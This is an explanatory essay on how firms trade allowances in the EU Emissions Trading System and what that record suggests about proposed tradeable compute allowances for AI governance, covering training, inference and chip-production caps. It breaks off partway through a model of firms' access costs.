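# What trading in the EU carbon market predicts for tradeable compute allowances in AI governance

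## What is an emissions trading system, and what would a compute allowance be?

An emissions trading system limits pollution through cap-and-trade. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits the total of some activity, issues allowances that add up to the limit, and lets companies settle who does how much by buying and selling them. Each allowance is a right to one unit of the activity. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the unit is one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Once a year, every company under the cap must surrender, or hand back to the regulator, enough allowances to cover its emissions.

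Several writers have proposed the same arrangement for the computing power used for advanced AI. A company would need allowances to use or build more than a certain amount of computing power, and could buy them from companies with spare allowances. Nobody has tried this, but the EU carbon market has run since 2005, and its registry records which companies bought allowances, which sold them and which did neither. That record is the best available guide to what companies might do with compute allowances, though carbon and computing differ in ways that limit how well it predicts their behaviour.

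### Two firms and twenty tonnes

Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes a year. The government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 180, so it issues 180 allowances, 90 to each firm. The first firm can cut emissions for €20 a tonne. The second has already made its cheap improvements, so each further tonne would cost it €80. If the firms can't trade allowances, each cuts ten tonnes, which costs the first firm €200 and the second €800, or €1,000 in total.

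Now let them trade. The first firm cuts 20 tonnes for €400 and has ten allowances left over. The second cuts nothing and buys those ten. Any price between €20 and €80 suits both. At €50 the second firm pays €500 instead of €800, while the first spends €400, receives €500, and ends up €100 ahead instead of €200 behind. Emissions come to 180 tonnes either way, because the number of allowances has not changed, but the cost of getting there has fallen from €1,000 to €400. (The €500 that passes between the firms is not a cost to the two of them taken together.)

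Getting the allowances for free doesn't change either firm's incentive. The first firm could use all 90 and go on polluting, but it could sell each allowance for €50, and avoiding the tonne of emissions that allowance would cover costs it only €20.

In practice, each extra tonne costs a firm more to cut, and this rising cost determines the price of an allowance. Suppose that cutting *a* tonnes costs the first firm *a*² euros in total, and cutting *b* tonnes costs the second 4*b*² euros. The last tonne then costs them about 2*a* and 8*b* euros. If each firm cuts ten tonnes, those costs are again €20 and €80, so both still gain from trading, but they stop sooner, when 2*a* = 8*b*. Since *a* and *b* must add up to 20, the first firm cuts 16 tonnes and the second cuts four. The last tonne then costs each firm €32, which is the price of an allowance. The first firm sells six allowances to the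 second, and the total cost of the cuts falls from €500 to €320.

The same reasoning works for thousands of firms. Each firm cuts emissions as long as cutting the next tonne costs less than an allowance, and buys allowances once it costs more. All firms face the same allowance price, so the last tonne each one cuts ends up costing the same. No other division of the cuts would be cheaper, because if one firm's last tonne cost more to cut than another's, shifting that cut from the first firm to the second would save money.

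### What a market without friction would look like

Economists use this ideal result as a benchmark for real markets. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions the EU market would have to meet to achieve it. Trading would have to cost firms nothing beyond the price of the allowances. Intermediaries (banks, funds and trading houses that trade allowances but don't have to surrender any) would have to absorb any surge in buying or selling without moving the price. And all traders would need to have the same information about future scarcity.

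Their benchmark also includes banking, which means keeping unused allowances for a later compliance year. Banking links today's price to the expected future price through the equation *p*₀ = δE₀[*p*₁], where *p*₀ is the price now, E₀[*p*₁] is the price traders expect next period, and δ is a factor slightly below one that allows for the cost of tying up money in the meantime. If traders expected a higher price than this, they would buy allowances now and hold them, which would raise today's price until the equation held again. The link is weaker in the other direction because firms cannot borrow allowances from future years. When the whole market has used up its banked allowances, today's price can stay above the discounted future price without trading bringing it down.

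Borri and colleagues draw three implications from the benchmark. The first is that almost every firm should trade. A firm would sit out only if its starting allowances happened to match its cheapest plan for cutting emissions and banking allowances, which they call a knife-edge outcome. In the example above, the firms would have had no reason to trade if the government had given them 84 and 96 allowances instead of 90 each. A regulator that allocates by past emissions or by a technical formula could match the plans of thousands of firms only by luck.

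Predictable demand should also be reflected in the price already. If every firm has to surrender allowances by the end of April, traders know in January that many firms will be buying before the deadline. Anyone who expected this to raise the price would buy earlier, so by April the price would rise only by the ordinary return on money.

Finally, routine purchases should not help predict prices. Suppose a firm buys 5,000 allowances because its emissions exceeded its allocation by 5,000 tonnes, and anyone could have worked that out from published figures. The purchase adds no new information, so watching even a thousand like it would not help someone guess next month's price.

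The EU record departs from the benchmark on each of these points. Borri and colleagues use the benchmark to identify frictions, but they do not claim that the market is inefficient given those frictions. For example, a firm behaves sensibly when it ignores a gain smaller than the cost of the paperwork.

### The parts of the EU system

A firm that must surrender allowances under the EU system is called an operator. The system first covered power stations and heavy industry, then added airlines in 2012 and shipping in 2024. That year it covered 8,704 industrial and energy installations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from the International Carbon Action Partnership. Capped emissions made up about 35% of the EU's total in 2023.

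The rules have changed from one multi-year phase to the next, most of all in how operators get their allowances.

| Phase | Years | Cap, in million tonnes | How allowances reached operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2005–2007 | 2,096 (in 2005) | Mostly free, according to past emissions |
| 2 | 2008–2012 | 2,049 (in 2008) | About 90% free, about 3% by auction |
| 3 | 2013–2020 | 2,084 (in 2013), falling to 1,816 (in 2020) | Up to 57% of the cap by auction |
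| 4 | 2021–2030 | 1,185 (in 2026) | Up to 57% of the cap by auction |

The caps are not strictly comparable because countries and industries joined over time and the United Kingdom left in 2021. The figures all come from ICAP and exclude aviation, which has had its own cap.

Since 2013 most power producers have had to buy their allowances, while manufacturers still get many for free, which is called free allocation. Each factory gets the allowances it would need if its emissions per unit of product matched the average for the cleanest tenth of installations in its industry. Factories dirtier than this benchmark have to buy more allowances, and cleaner ones can sell their surplus. Governments sell most of the remaining allowances in auctions, which are now held daily. The average auction price in 2025 was €73.43. Operators and intermediaries can bid in the auctions and trade with each other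 afterwards in the secondary market. Borri and colleagues looked for their patterns in this secondary trading, not in the auctions.

Each year's emissions go through the same steps. Take an operator's emissions in 2017. The operator measured them during the year under a plan that its national authority had approved. By the end of February 2018 its free allocation for 2018 arrived. By the end of March it had to have its emissions report for 2017 certified by an independent verifier, and by the end of April it had to surrender one allowance for every tonne in that report. (The EU has since moved the surrender date: the deadline is now 30 September, as the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* sets out.)

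Operators received their free allowances for the new year two months before they had to surrender allowances for the old one. An operator that did not have enough could therefore use the new year's allowances to cover the old year's emissions and postpone buying. Within a phase, this worked much like borrowing a year ahead, which the rules otherwise forbid. Firms have been able to bank allowances for later use since 2008, but those from the pilot phase of 2005 to 2007 could not be carried forward, and they became nearly worthless as that phase ended.

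An operator that misses the deadline pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne, and the authorities publish its name. It still owes the missing allowances after paying, so the penalty does not cap their price. Borri and colleagues put compliance at close to 100%, so the only open questions are when operators get their allowances and from whom.

### What the registry shows, and when

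All these allowances are entries in an online database, the Union Registry. It keeps track of who owns how many, much as a bank does with its customers' money. The public record of transfers between its accounts is the European Union Transaction Log. The raw log is awkward to use, because it does not link accounts, installations and transfers to one another. Abrell (2024), in *Database for the European Union Transaction Log*, rebuilt those links, and he sorts the accounts into three broad types:

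- Operator holding accounts belong to installations and airlines under the cap, which use them to receive, transfer and surrender allowances.
- Person holding accounts belong to everybody else who trades. Despite the name, the holder is usually a company, such as a bank or a trading house.
- Administrative accounts belong to the authorities, which issue allowances from them and take surrendered ones back.

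In January 2021 the European Commission turned the existing person holding accounts into "trading accounts", but studies of the earlier years keep the old name. Person accounts are far fewer than operator accounts, yet Borri and colleagues found that they handle most of the traded value. The distinction helps researchers infer why allowances are traded, because only operators face the surrender deadline. When allowances move from person accounts to operator accounts in April, researchers can be fairly sure that they are for meeting that deadline. Account type is still an imperfect guide to motive, since one company may hold accounts of more than one type.

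For each transfer, the log records the two account holders, the number of allowances, the type of transaction, and the date and time. It does not record the price, because the regulation behind the registry does not require account holders to report it (EUR-Lex, 2023). Borri and colleagues instead used the daily settlement price of a futures contract for delivery in December. The log can show that a cement maker bought 10,000 allowances on a certain afternoon in April, and the futures price shows roughly what allowances cost that day, but neither shows what the cement maker paid.

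The public also has to wait at least three years to see transfers. Under the same regulation, those completed by 30 September of one year are published on 1 October three years later. Until then they are confidential, though police, tax authorities and financial supervisors can ask to see them. The list that the European Commission posted in October 2025 runs only to 1 October 2022, so the evidence on EU trading stops there. Borri and colleagues' 2.8 million records run from February 2005 to September 2022, all years with an April deadline. The next year of transfers was due in October 2026, the month in which they dated their paper.

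### Compute, and why regulators like to count it

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for computing power. It can mean both the machines and the work they do. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the amount of compute a task uses to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

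AI chips are processors suited to doing large amounts of this arithmetic at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and some companies design their own chips for particular algorithms. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of 10¹⁹ a second. If they ran without stopping, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the order of magnitude that lawmakers argue about, in 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months.

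A training run is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit huge amounts of data. Inference is the computation involved in using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But hundreds of millions of people may use a popular model, and over time its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A cap on training would therefore restrict something very different from a cap on all AI computing.

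Regulators are interested in compute because they can measure it and because few companies have much of it. Training a leading model requires a great deal of compute, which developers can estimate before a run begins and an inspector can check afterwards. Training at the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, so a rule that applies only above some large number of FLOP does not affect universities and small companies. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, adds that cloud providers already track usage to the GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour) because they bill for it. He also notes that frontier development is concentrated in "a handful of firms", the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

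There is no agreed standard for what counts as "training compute". Most estimates include only the final main run, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The same number of FLOPs also produces better models over time. According to research cited in the compute-thresholds article, improved algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Christoph, who favours tradeable permits, concedes that "compute is not harm", so a regulator would be capping a proxy for the harm it wants to prevent.

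So far, laws that mention compute have used it as a threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced one, which President Trump later revoked, and the EU's 2024 AI Act has another. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as reporting and safety evaluations. As long as they carry out these duties, they may use as much compute as they can get. Total compute use has no limit, so there is nothing to trade.

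A compute allowance would be a tradeable right to use, or to build, a set amount of AI computing power under a fixed total. No tradeable compute scheme is in force anywhere, so how companies would trade allowances can only be predicted. Christoph asks his readers to imagine such a scheme. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, call for both research into such a market and its introduction. Measuring compute use has yet to start in earnest. In November 2026 Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and let outside auditors check the reports. He presents this as a first step, and argues that almost no restriction on AI research could be verified without it.

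Compute allowances are easy to confuse with compute futures. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of derivatives markets, was asking for comments on such contracts. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that by October the commission had two of them under review, both tied to the cost of renting chips. A company can use such a future to protect itself against a rise in rental prices, or to bet on one. Unlike an allowance, the future does not give permission to compute, and a company that never buys one may still run as many chips as it can afford.

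## Who has proposed tradeable compute allowances, and what would be traded?

A regulator could cap the production of AI chips, their use to train models, or their use to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Three proposals from 2026 would each cap a different one. Christoph would cap large training runs, to make developers spend more on safety. Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, governments cap the production of chips and robots as part of a plan, called Plan A, to delay AI that is smarter than humans in every way.

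### Allowances for training runs

Under Christoph's proposal, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of a model's capability. It would then limit the total compute for those runs over some period, and developers would need allowances for the compute they use, which he calls permits. He expects auctions to raise money for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them, so developers would have to buy at least some of their allowances. He does not say whether they would get any for free.

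The number of allowances needed per unit of compute would vary with risk, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide always requires one allowance. Independent evaluators would judge a developer's safeguards and the risk of people misusing its models, and their assessment would set a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of allowances the developer needs. Christoph gives no numbers, but if one allowance covered 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would normally need 100 allowances. A multiplier of 0.8 would reduce that to 80, and one of 1.5 would raise it to 150. If allowances cost $1 million each, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save $70 million on that run, so the developer could spend anything less than that on security and testing and still save money.

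Because of the multiplier, the total compute that a fixed number of allowances permits also depends on developers' safety scores. If the regulator issued 1,000 of these allowances and every developer scored 0.8, they could train with a total of 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If every developer scored 1.5, they could use only about half as much. Christoph may well intend this, since he compares the scheme to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. But a regulator that wanted to hold total compute constant would have to issue fewer allowances as safety scores improved.

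He also does not specify when the evaluation would happen. Nobody can fully test a model before it exists, so a developer might have to buy allowances before knowing how many it needs, which would affect how it trades.

Christoph would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating penalties. In the EU system, by contrast, a verifier certifies every operator's report every year. Random audits leave some runs unchecked, so the penalty has to be larger to deter under-reporting. If auditors examine one run in ten and a developer can save $10 million by under-reporting, the penalty has to be more than $100 million for under-reporting to lose money on average. Christoph also warns that developers might split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold.

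### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi would cap compute for inference but not for training, because they think a cap on all compute would be unrealistic and would hurt research. AI companies earn most of their money from inference, and Bornstein and Bedi cite studies that found it causes an outsized share of AI's emissions. Under their scheme, a governing body would give free allowances each year to every company whose compute use exceeds some threshold. Companies could use, sell or bank the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi call for a harsh penalty for companies that use more than they hold, but don't specify its size.

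The allowances are in units of power, for instance one megawatt each. Bornstein and Bedi estimate from 2025 figures that OpenAI used about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts. That is an average of 35 megawatts, so OpenAI would have needed about 35 allowances. It is not clear whether an allowance would let a company draw up to one megawatt at any moment or use the equivalent energy, 8,760 megawatt-hours, at any time during the year. A company with busy afternoons and quiet nights would need more allowances if the limit applied at every moment.

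Each company's allocation comes from a formula that regulators already use for carbon:

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*A* is the number of allowances. *O* is the company's output, which here is the number of FLOP it performs and for a steelmaker would be tonnes of steel. *B* is the benchmark, the power that a suitably efficient company needs per FLOP. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1. The governing body could raise it for a company that runs on clean electricity or might otherwise move elsewhere, and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels or broke the rules the year before.

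Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of inference, and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of inference, so each company gets 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80 and sells the other 20 to its rival, which needs 120. The purpose of the scheme is to reward efficiency in this way.

Now suppose both companies double their inference. Once the formula catches up, each gets 200 allowances. They need 160 and 240, so one sells 40 to the other. Both companies comply with the rules, yet their total power use has gone from 200 to 400, because the number of allowances has grown along with the activity it was supposed to limit. EU manufacturers get free allowances by a similar formula, but within a total that the EU sets in advance. Bornstein and Bedi set no such total. They mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years, but this would only delay the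 growth in allowances. They also expect the benchmark to become stricter as companies become more efficient, but if inference doubled every year, the benchmark would have to halve every year to keep total power constant.

In the same paper, they distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, in which companies earn credits for beating a baseline and total emissions can keep rising as the industry grows. Their scheme looks more like a credit programme by that distinction.

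They expect start-ups to earn money by selling spare allowances, but they don't give the compute threshold above which companies would receive allowances. If the threshold were high enough to spare start-ups the paperwork, start-ups would have no allowances to sell.

### A theorem with the price put in by hand

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their scheme. In their model, a company that uses *x* FLOP gets a model whose error is 1/*x*ᵏ, where *k* is a positive number that sets how quickly the error shrinks as compute grows. Each FLOP costs *a* in electricity, cooling and the like. The company chooses *x* to make the sum of error and running cost, 1/*x*ᵏ + *ax*, as small as possible. It keeps adding compute until the improvement from one more FLOP, *k*/*x*ᵏ⁺¹, is worth only what that FLOP costs, *a*. Solving for *x* gives

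*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

With trading, each FLOP also uses up an allowance with a price of *b*. Its cost per FLOP is therefore *a* + *b*, whether it buys the allowance or already has one it could sell, and it uses

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)),

which is smaller for any positive *b*. As an illustration, take *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, in arbitrary units. Without the scheme the company uses the square root of 1/0.01, which is 10. With it, the company uses the square root of 1/0.04, which is 5. As with carbon, free allowances don't change the answer: a company with allowances for 10 units sells five, and one with allowances for three buys two, but both use five.

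The algebra is right, but the theorem assumes *b*. In a real market, *b* would depend on the supply of allowances and the demand for them. Suppose ten identical companies each had allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.03, each would want to use five and sell five, so 50 units would be for sale with no buyers. The price would fall to zero, and every company would go back to using 10. A price of 0.03 can last only if the companies have allowances for five units each on average, which means the regulator has already halved the total. So the theorem shows how a company would respond to an allowance price, but not that the scheme would produce one. There is reason to doubt that it would, since the allocation formula lets the total grow with use.

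The same problem affects their finding that some companies would be better off under the scheme. In the example, error and running cost add up to 0.20 without it. A company with allowances for 10 units would have an error of 0.20, running costs of 0.05 and sales income of 0.15, for a net 0.10. That is a real gain for this company, but its income comes out of other companies' pockets. If all the companies had allowances for five units, nobody would trade and each would end up at 0.25, worse off than before. (A regulator might still think this worthwhile, because the model doesn't count the benefits of using less power.)

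The model covers a single year, so it leaves out banking and the effect of this year's use on next year's allocation. Suppose a company exactly at the benchmark receives, for each FLOP it uses this year, a free allowance for one more FLOP next year, worth 95% of today's price. An extra FLOP would then effectively cost it 0.0015 in allowances instead of 0.03. At the same allowance price, it would use about 9.3 units, only slightly less than the 10 it would use with no scheme.

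The model also can't predict whether AI companies would behave like firms in the EU market. It assumes that companies can trade any quantity at one price, without paperwork, staff or a deadline. Like the frictionless benchmark for carbon, it leaves out anything that might make companies avoid trading or buy late.

### Permits to build chips and robots

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The countries in the deal confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and limit how many chips and robots it can produce, and companies need permits to build either. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote the central rule, under which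 governments sell the permits "to the highest bidder" and companies can then trade them freely. The revenue goes to the public as a Citizen's Dividend.

This cap would rise very fast. According to passages quoted in *plan a by ai 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production could grow fourfold each year, and the American cap for 2032 would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, used here as a unit for adding up chips of different speeds.) Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give a slower rate, a doubling each year. Even so, companies in the scenario want to build much more than the cap allows, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. At that price, permits for 80 million robots would cost $16 trillion. The LessWrong reviewer expects an even higher price under the plan's assumptions, and thinks this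 part of the deal would be the hardest for countries to negotiate.

The EU cap, by contrast, falls over time, so a firm that expects scarcity has a reason to bank allowances. With supply growing fourfold a year, permits would become scarcer only if demand grew faster. A company that did not expect that would have good reason to wait before buying.

Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots whose revenue funds a basic income. A $200,000 permit and a $200,000 tax do add the same amount to a company's cost of building one more robot. But with a tax, the government sets the price and companies decide how many to build, whereas with permits, the government sets the number and trading determines the price. Growiec and colleagues add that permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because companies have to buy them before they build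 anything.

The permits might be easier to trade than the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) explains that Plan A would require factories, customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would also need official permission to resell their chips. A company that couldn't get enough permits therefore couldn't count on buying second-hand chips instead.

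The same essay describes a second, conditional market. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret today. But if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests that governments might cap production and let companies trade allowances for it. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, and the redesigned chips would need no cap. Without an AI-driven economic boom, production would not double until the mid-2030s.

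### Where the designs differ, and where they are blank

A cap can apply to a flow (the amount that companies use over a period) or to a stock (the amount that exists). The proposals by Christoph and by Bornstein and Bedi would cap flows, while Plan A's permits control additions to the stock of machines. The Plan A column below is based on the passages about permits quoted by Growiec and colleagues and by the LessWrong review, not on the plan's separate supplements on compute and economics.

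| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Training compute, adjusted for risk | Power used for inference, such as one megawatt | Right to build robots or chips |
| Who needs allowances | Developers with high-stakes training runs | Companies above some level of compute use | Companies that build chips or robots |
| Stock or flow | Flow | Flow | Additions to the stock |
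| Allocation | Auctions; any free share unspecified | Free, by formula | Sale to the highest bidder |
| Banking | Unspecified | Allowed | Unspecified |
| Deadline | Unspecified | Yearly cycle, but no date | Unspecified, but companies buy before building |
| Who may trade | Unspecified | Companies; banks and funds not mentioned | Permits trade freely; eligible traders unspecified |

The unspecified details include several that would decide whether the EU patterns recur, such as the deadline for surrendering allowances. Purchases in the EU bunch because thousands of operators have to surrender allowances by the same date. If each AI developer had to surrender allowances before starting a training run, the dates would depend on the developers' own schedules, and there might be no common rush. Bornstein and Bedi's yearly cycle would be more likely to produce one if all companies had to settle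 their accounts on the same day.

Free allocation also affects how much companies need to buy. A company that gets nearly enough allowances for free can ignore the market for most of the year. One that gets none has to buy them, but it might do so entirely at auction and never trade afterwards. Borri and colleagues count only trading after the auctions, so such a company would look inactive by their measure even though it had bought every allowance it used.

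Who may trade matters just as much, because so few companies train frontier models. Unless banks and funds could hold allowances, a developer that needed more after an auction would have to buy them from another AI company, quite possibly a direct rival. The EU evidence on informed trading also depends on comparing operators with intermediaries, so nobody could repeat that test in a market without intermediaries.

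### Limits that companies cannot trade

Governments and researchers have also proposed compute limits without trading. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that set quotas for the AI chips most countries could import. Countries could not sell their unused quotas to each other. In May 2025, before the main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. American policy has since relied more on individual deals and conditions of sale. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes multibillion-dollar partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In January 2026 the administration attached conditions to the sale of certain chips to China, including identity checks on customers and laboratory tests of the chips' performance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

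Other proposals would limit what each company does with its own chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the same people as Plan A, sets out options for the United States. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for ways to pace AI development deliberately. The simplest option is a temporary pause. Another would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. A third would bar companies from using AI models in AI research until, say, nine months after the models finish training. The last would cap risk at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating how close each company comes to the cap.

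None of these limits is tradeable. Under the 70% and 25% rules, a company with 100,000 equally fast chips could use 5,000 of them to improve its models, but it couldn't buy another company's right to use 5,000 more. The rules also wouldn't fix the total number of chips used for this work, because a company that doubled its chips could double the number it used to improve its models. The AI Futures Project's list of ways a government might enforce a pace includes percentage limits, absolute limits, taxes and subsidies, but not trading.

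There is a good reason not to allow trading if the aim is to slow down the most advanced developer. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so the climate is unaffected when one factory buys another's allowance. But if ten AI companies were each allowed to use 5,000 chips to improve their models, and one bought the other nine companies' allowances, it could use 50,000 chips. The total would be the same, but that company could train a model that none of the ten could have trained in the same time without the trade.

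## Why do many firms in the EU system not trade?

In a given year, about 37% of the firms under the EU cap neither buy nor sell allowances in the secondary market. Borri and colleagues put the share at nearly 60% in Phase 1, over 35% in Phases 2 and 3, and about 23% in Phase 4 up to September 2022. Without friction, almost all of these firms would trade. The reason they don't matters for compute too, because paperwork would probably not deter a company with its own trading desk, whereas a generous free allocation might keep any company out of the market.

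The share fell gradually, from 36% in 2012 to 27% in 2019 and 25% in 2020. The Phase 4 figure may even be slightly too high, because the records for 2022 miss firms that traded only in the last three months of the year.

### How a firm comes to count as inactive

Borri and colleagues ignore every transfer to or from an administrative account, so receiving free allowances and surrendering them do not count as trading. They also cancel out transfers between accounts of the same company. A cement maker that receives 10,000 free allowances, surrenders 9,500 and keeps the other 500 has therefore met its obligation without trading. The same is true of a power company that buys everything it needs at auction. But a firm that buys ten allowances from a bank counts as a trader for that year.

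Many of the firms that count as traders trade very little. The median firm trades about 3,700 allowances a year, and a tenth trade fewer than 100. A few very active firms raise the average to about 95,000, but nine in ten trade less than that.

The share of firms that don't trade also depends on whether the count includes April, the surrender month. In the compliance years from 2009 to 2022, operators had made no market trade before April about half the time. Some then bought allowances in April, so they count as traders in the annual figure. The 37% are firms that did not trade even at the deadline.

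Finally, the result depends on what counts as a firm. The registry lists account holders, and LIFE COASE's *EU Carbon market indicators*, a technical note from an EU-funded project, warns that one firm may have several. Borri and colleagues instead group accounts by company registration number, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "firm". A corporate group with five subsidiaries still counts as five firms, though.

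### The same firms stay out year after year

A firm that does not trade in one year is about 40 percentage points more likely to stay out the next year than a firm that does trade. If the share of firms staying out were 37% every year, this gap would mean that about 62% of last year's non-traders stayed out again, compared with about 22% of last year's traders.

The gap shrinks slowly, to 32 points after two years, 26 after three, 22 after four and 20 after five. If a firm's behaviour depended only on what it did the year before, the gap would fall to 16 points (0.4 × 0.4) after two years and to about one point after five. So the firms must differ in some lasting way that makes some of them more likely to stay out year after year. Conditions in particular years do not explain the gap, which hardly changes when Borri and colleagues control for the year. From 2013 onwards, the gap is slightly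 larger, at 44 points after one year.

These figures do not show what the lasting difference is. Some firms may face high trading costs, always get more allowances than they need, or belong to a group in which another company does the trading.

### Free allowances rarely match emissions

The simplest innocent explanation is that non-traders get about as many free allowances as they have to surrender. Borri and colleagues checked this by dividing each non-trader's free allocation by the number of allowances it surrendered that year. In a quarter of cases, free allowances covered at most 75% of what the firm surrendered, and in another quarter they exceeded it by at least 37%. The ratio was 0 at the 5th percentile and 4.93 at the 95th. A close match may explain some of the cases in the middle, but not the rest.

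An imbalance in one year doesn't necessarily force a firm to trade that year, though. For example, a firm that emits 10,000 tonnes a year and gets 7,500 free allowances can cover the first year's gap of 2,500 from the second year's allocation, which arrives before the first year's deadline. That leaves a gap of 5,000 for the second year, which it can cover from the third year's allocation, and so on. By the third deadline it has received four allocations, or 30,000 allowances, and surrendered 30,000. It doesn't have to buy until the fourth deadline. For three years it appears in the data as a non-trader with a ratio of 0.75, although it has needed neither savings nor a purchase.

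Firms appear to have done this. Operators could not use a new phase's allowances to cover emissions from the last year of the old phase, so they had to settle any gap they had been carrying forward. At all three end-of-phase deadlines, operators bought more than Borri and colleagues' model predicts. The excess was concentrated among firms whose free allocation covered most of their emissions, and these firms could have carried a small gap forward for longest.

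Firms with a surplus have even less reason to sell quickly. In the frictionless benchmark, a firm expects to do equally well by selling a spare allowance now or later. The benchmark predicts that almost every firm will trade at some point while it is under the cap, but a firm could still go without trading for a year or even several.

### How much banking can explain

Borri and colleagues conclude that banking is not the main reason firms don't trade. They reason that firms that save allowances should eventually come back to the market to use or sell them. If banking were the main reason, staying out in one year should not make a firm more likely to stay out in later years. They find that firms that stay out in one year are more likely to stay out even five years later.

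The test works for a firm that saves for a year or two, but not for one with a large surplus. Suppose a firm emits 10,000 tonnes a year and gets 13,700 free allowances in each of the five years of Phase 2. By the end it has banked 18,500. From 2013 on it gets only 8,000 a year, so it draws 2,000 a year from its bank, which lasts nine years. This firm could stay out of the market from 2008 to 2022 even if trading cost it nothing. In the regression it would count as evidence against banking, even though banking fully explains why it didn't trade.

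*EU Emissions Trading*, the Austrian research institute WIFO's study of more than 10,000 installations from 2005 to 2011, found that the cap was binding only in 2008 and that every other year had surplus allowances, partly because the economic crisis had reduced emissions.

The end of the pilot phase provides better evidence that banking is not the full explanation. Nobody had a reason to save Phase 1 allowances in 2007, because they were about to expire. Yet about 60% of operators did not trade that year, up from 53% the year before. By then a firm with a surplus would have earned almost nothing by selling it, which may well be why many did not bother.

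Banking allowances for later use probably explains many of the long periods without trading in Phases 2 and 3, but the persistence test cannot show how many. A better test would compare each firm's banked allowances with the emissions it still had to cover. If many non-traders held far more allowances than they could ever use, banking would be a poor explanation for why they did not trade.

### Groups that trade through one company

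Borri and colleagues acknowledge that if a corporate group does all its trading through one subsidiary, its other subsidiaries look inactive. Registry data can also overstate trading, because when one subsidiary sends allowances to another, the registry shows a transfer between two companies even though the allowances stay within the group.

Group structure is unlikely to account for most non-trading. In *Emissions trading with transaction costs*, Baudry, Faure and Quemin (2020) combined the records of installations into firms before examining who traded in Phase 2. They found that 30% of firms met their obligations without entering the market. Borri and colleagues' figure for the same phase is not much higher, at over 35%, and some of the difference may come from how the two studies count.

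The 30% of firms that did not trade produced only 10% of the emissions, so on average each emitted about a quarter as much as a firm that traded. This is what we would expect if trading involves costs that are about the same for small and large firms. It would be a strange coincidence if non-trading were only a result of how companies organise their subsidiaries.

### When trading costs more than it saves

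Before it can trade, a firm needs someone to follow the market, a manager to approve the purchase, and a bank or broker to buy from. The cost of all this is its access cost. Borri and colleagues' simplest model gives each firm a choice between buying early in the year and waiting for the surrender month, when buying requires no extra effort because the firm has to deal with its allowances anyway. The firm buys early only if

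*d* × (E[*p*ₐ] − *p*ₑ) ≥ *K*.

Here *d* is the firm's shortfall, the number of allowances it still has to obtain. E[*p*ₐ] is the price it expects in April, *p*ₑ is the price early in the year, and *K* is the access cost. The left side is what the firm expects to save by buying early.

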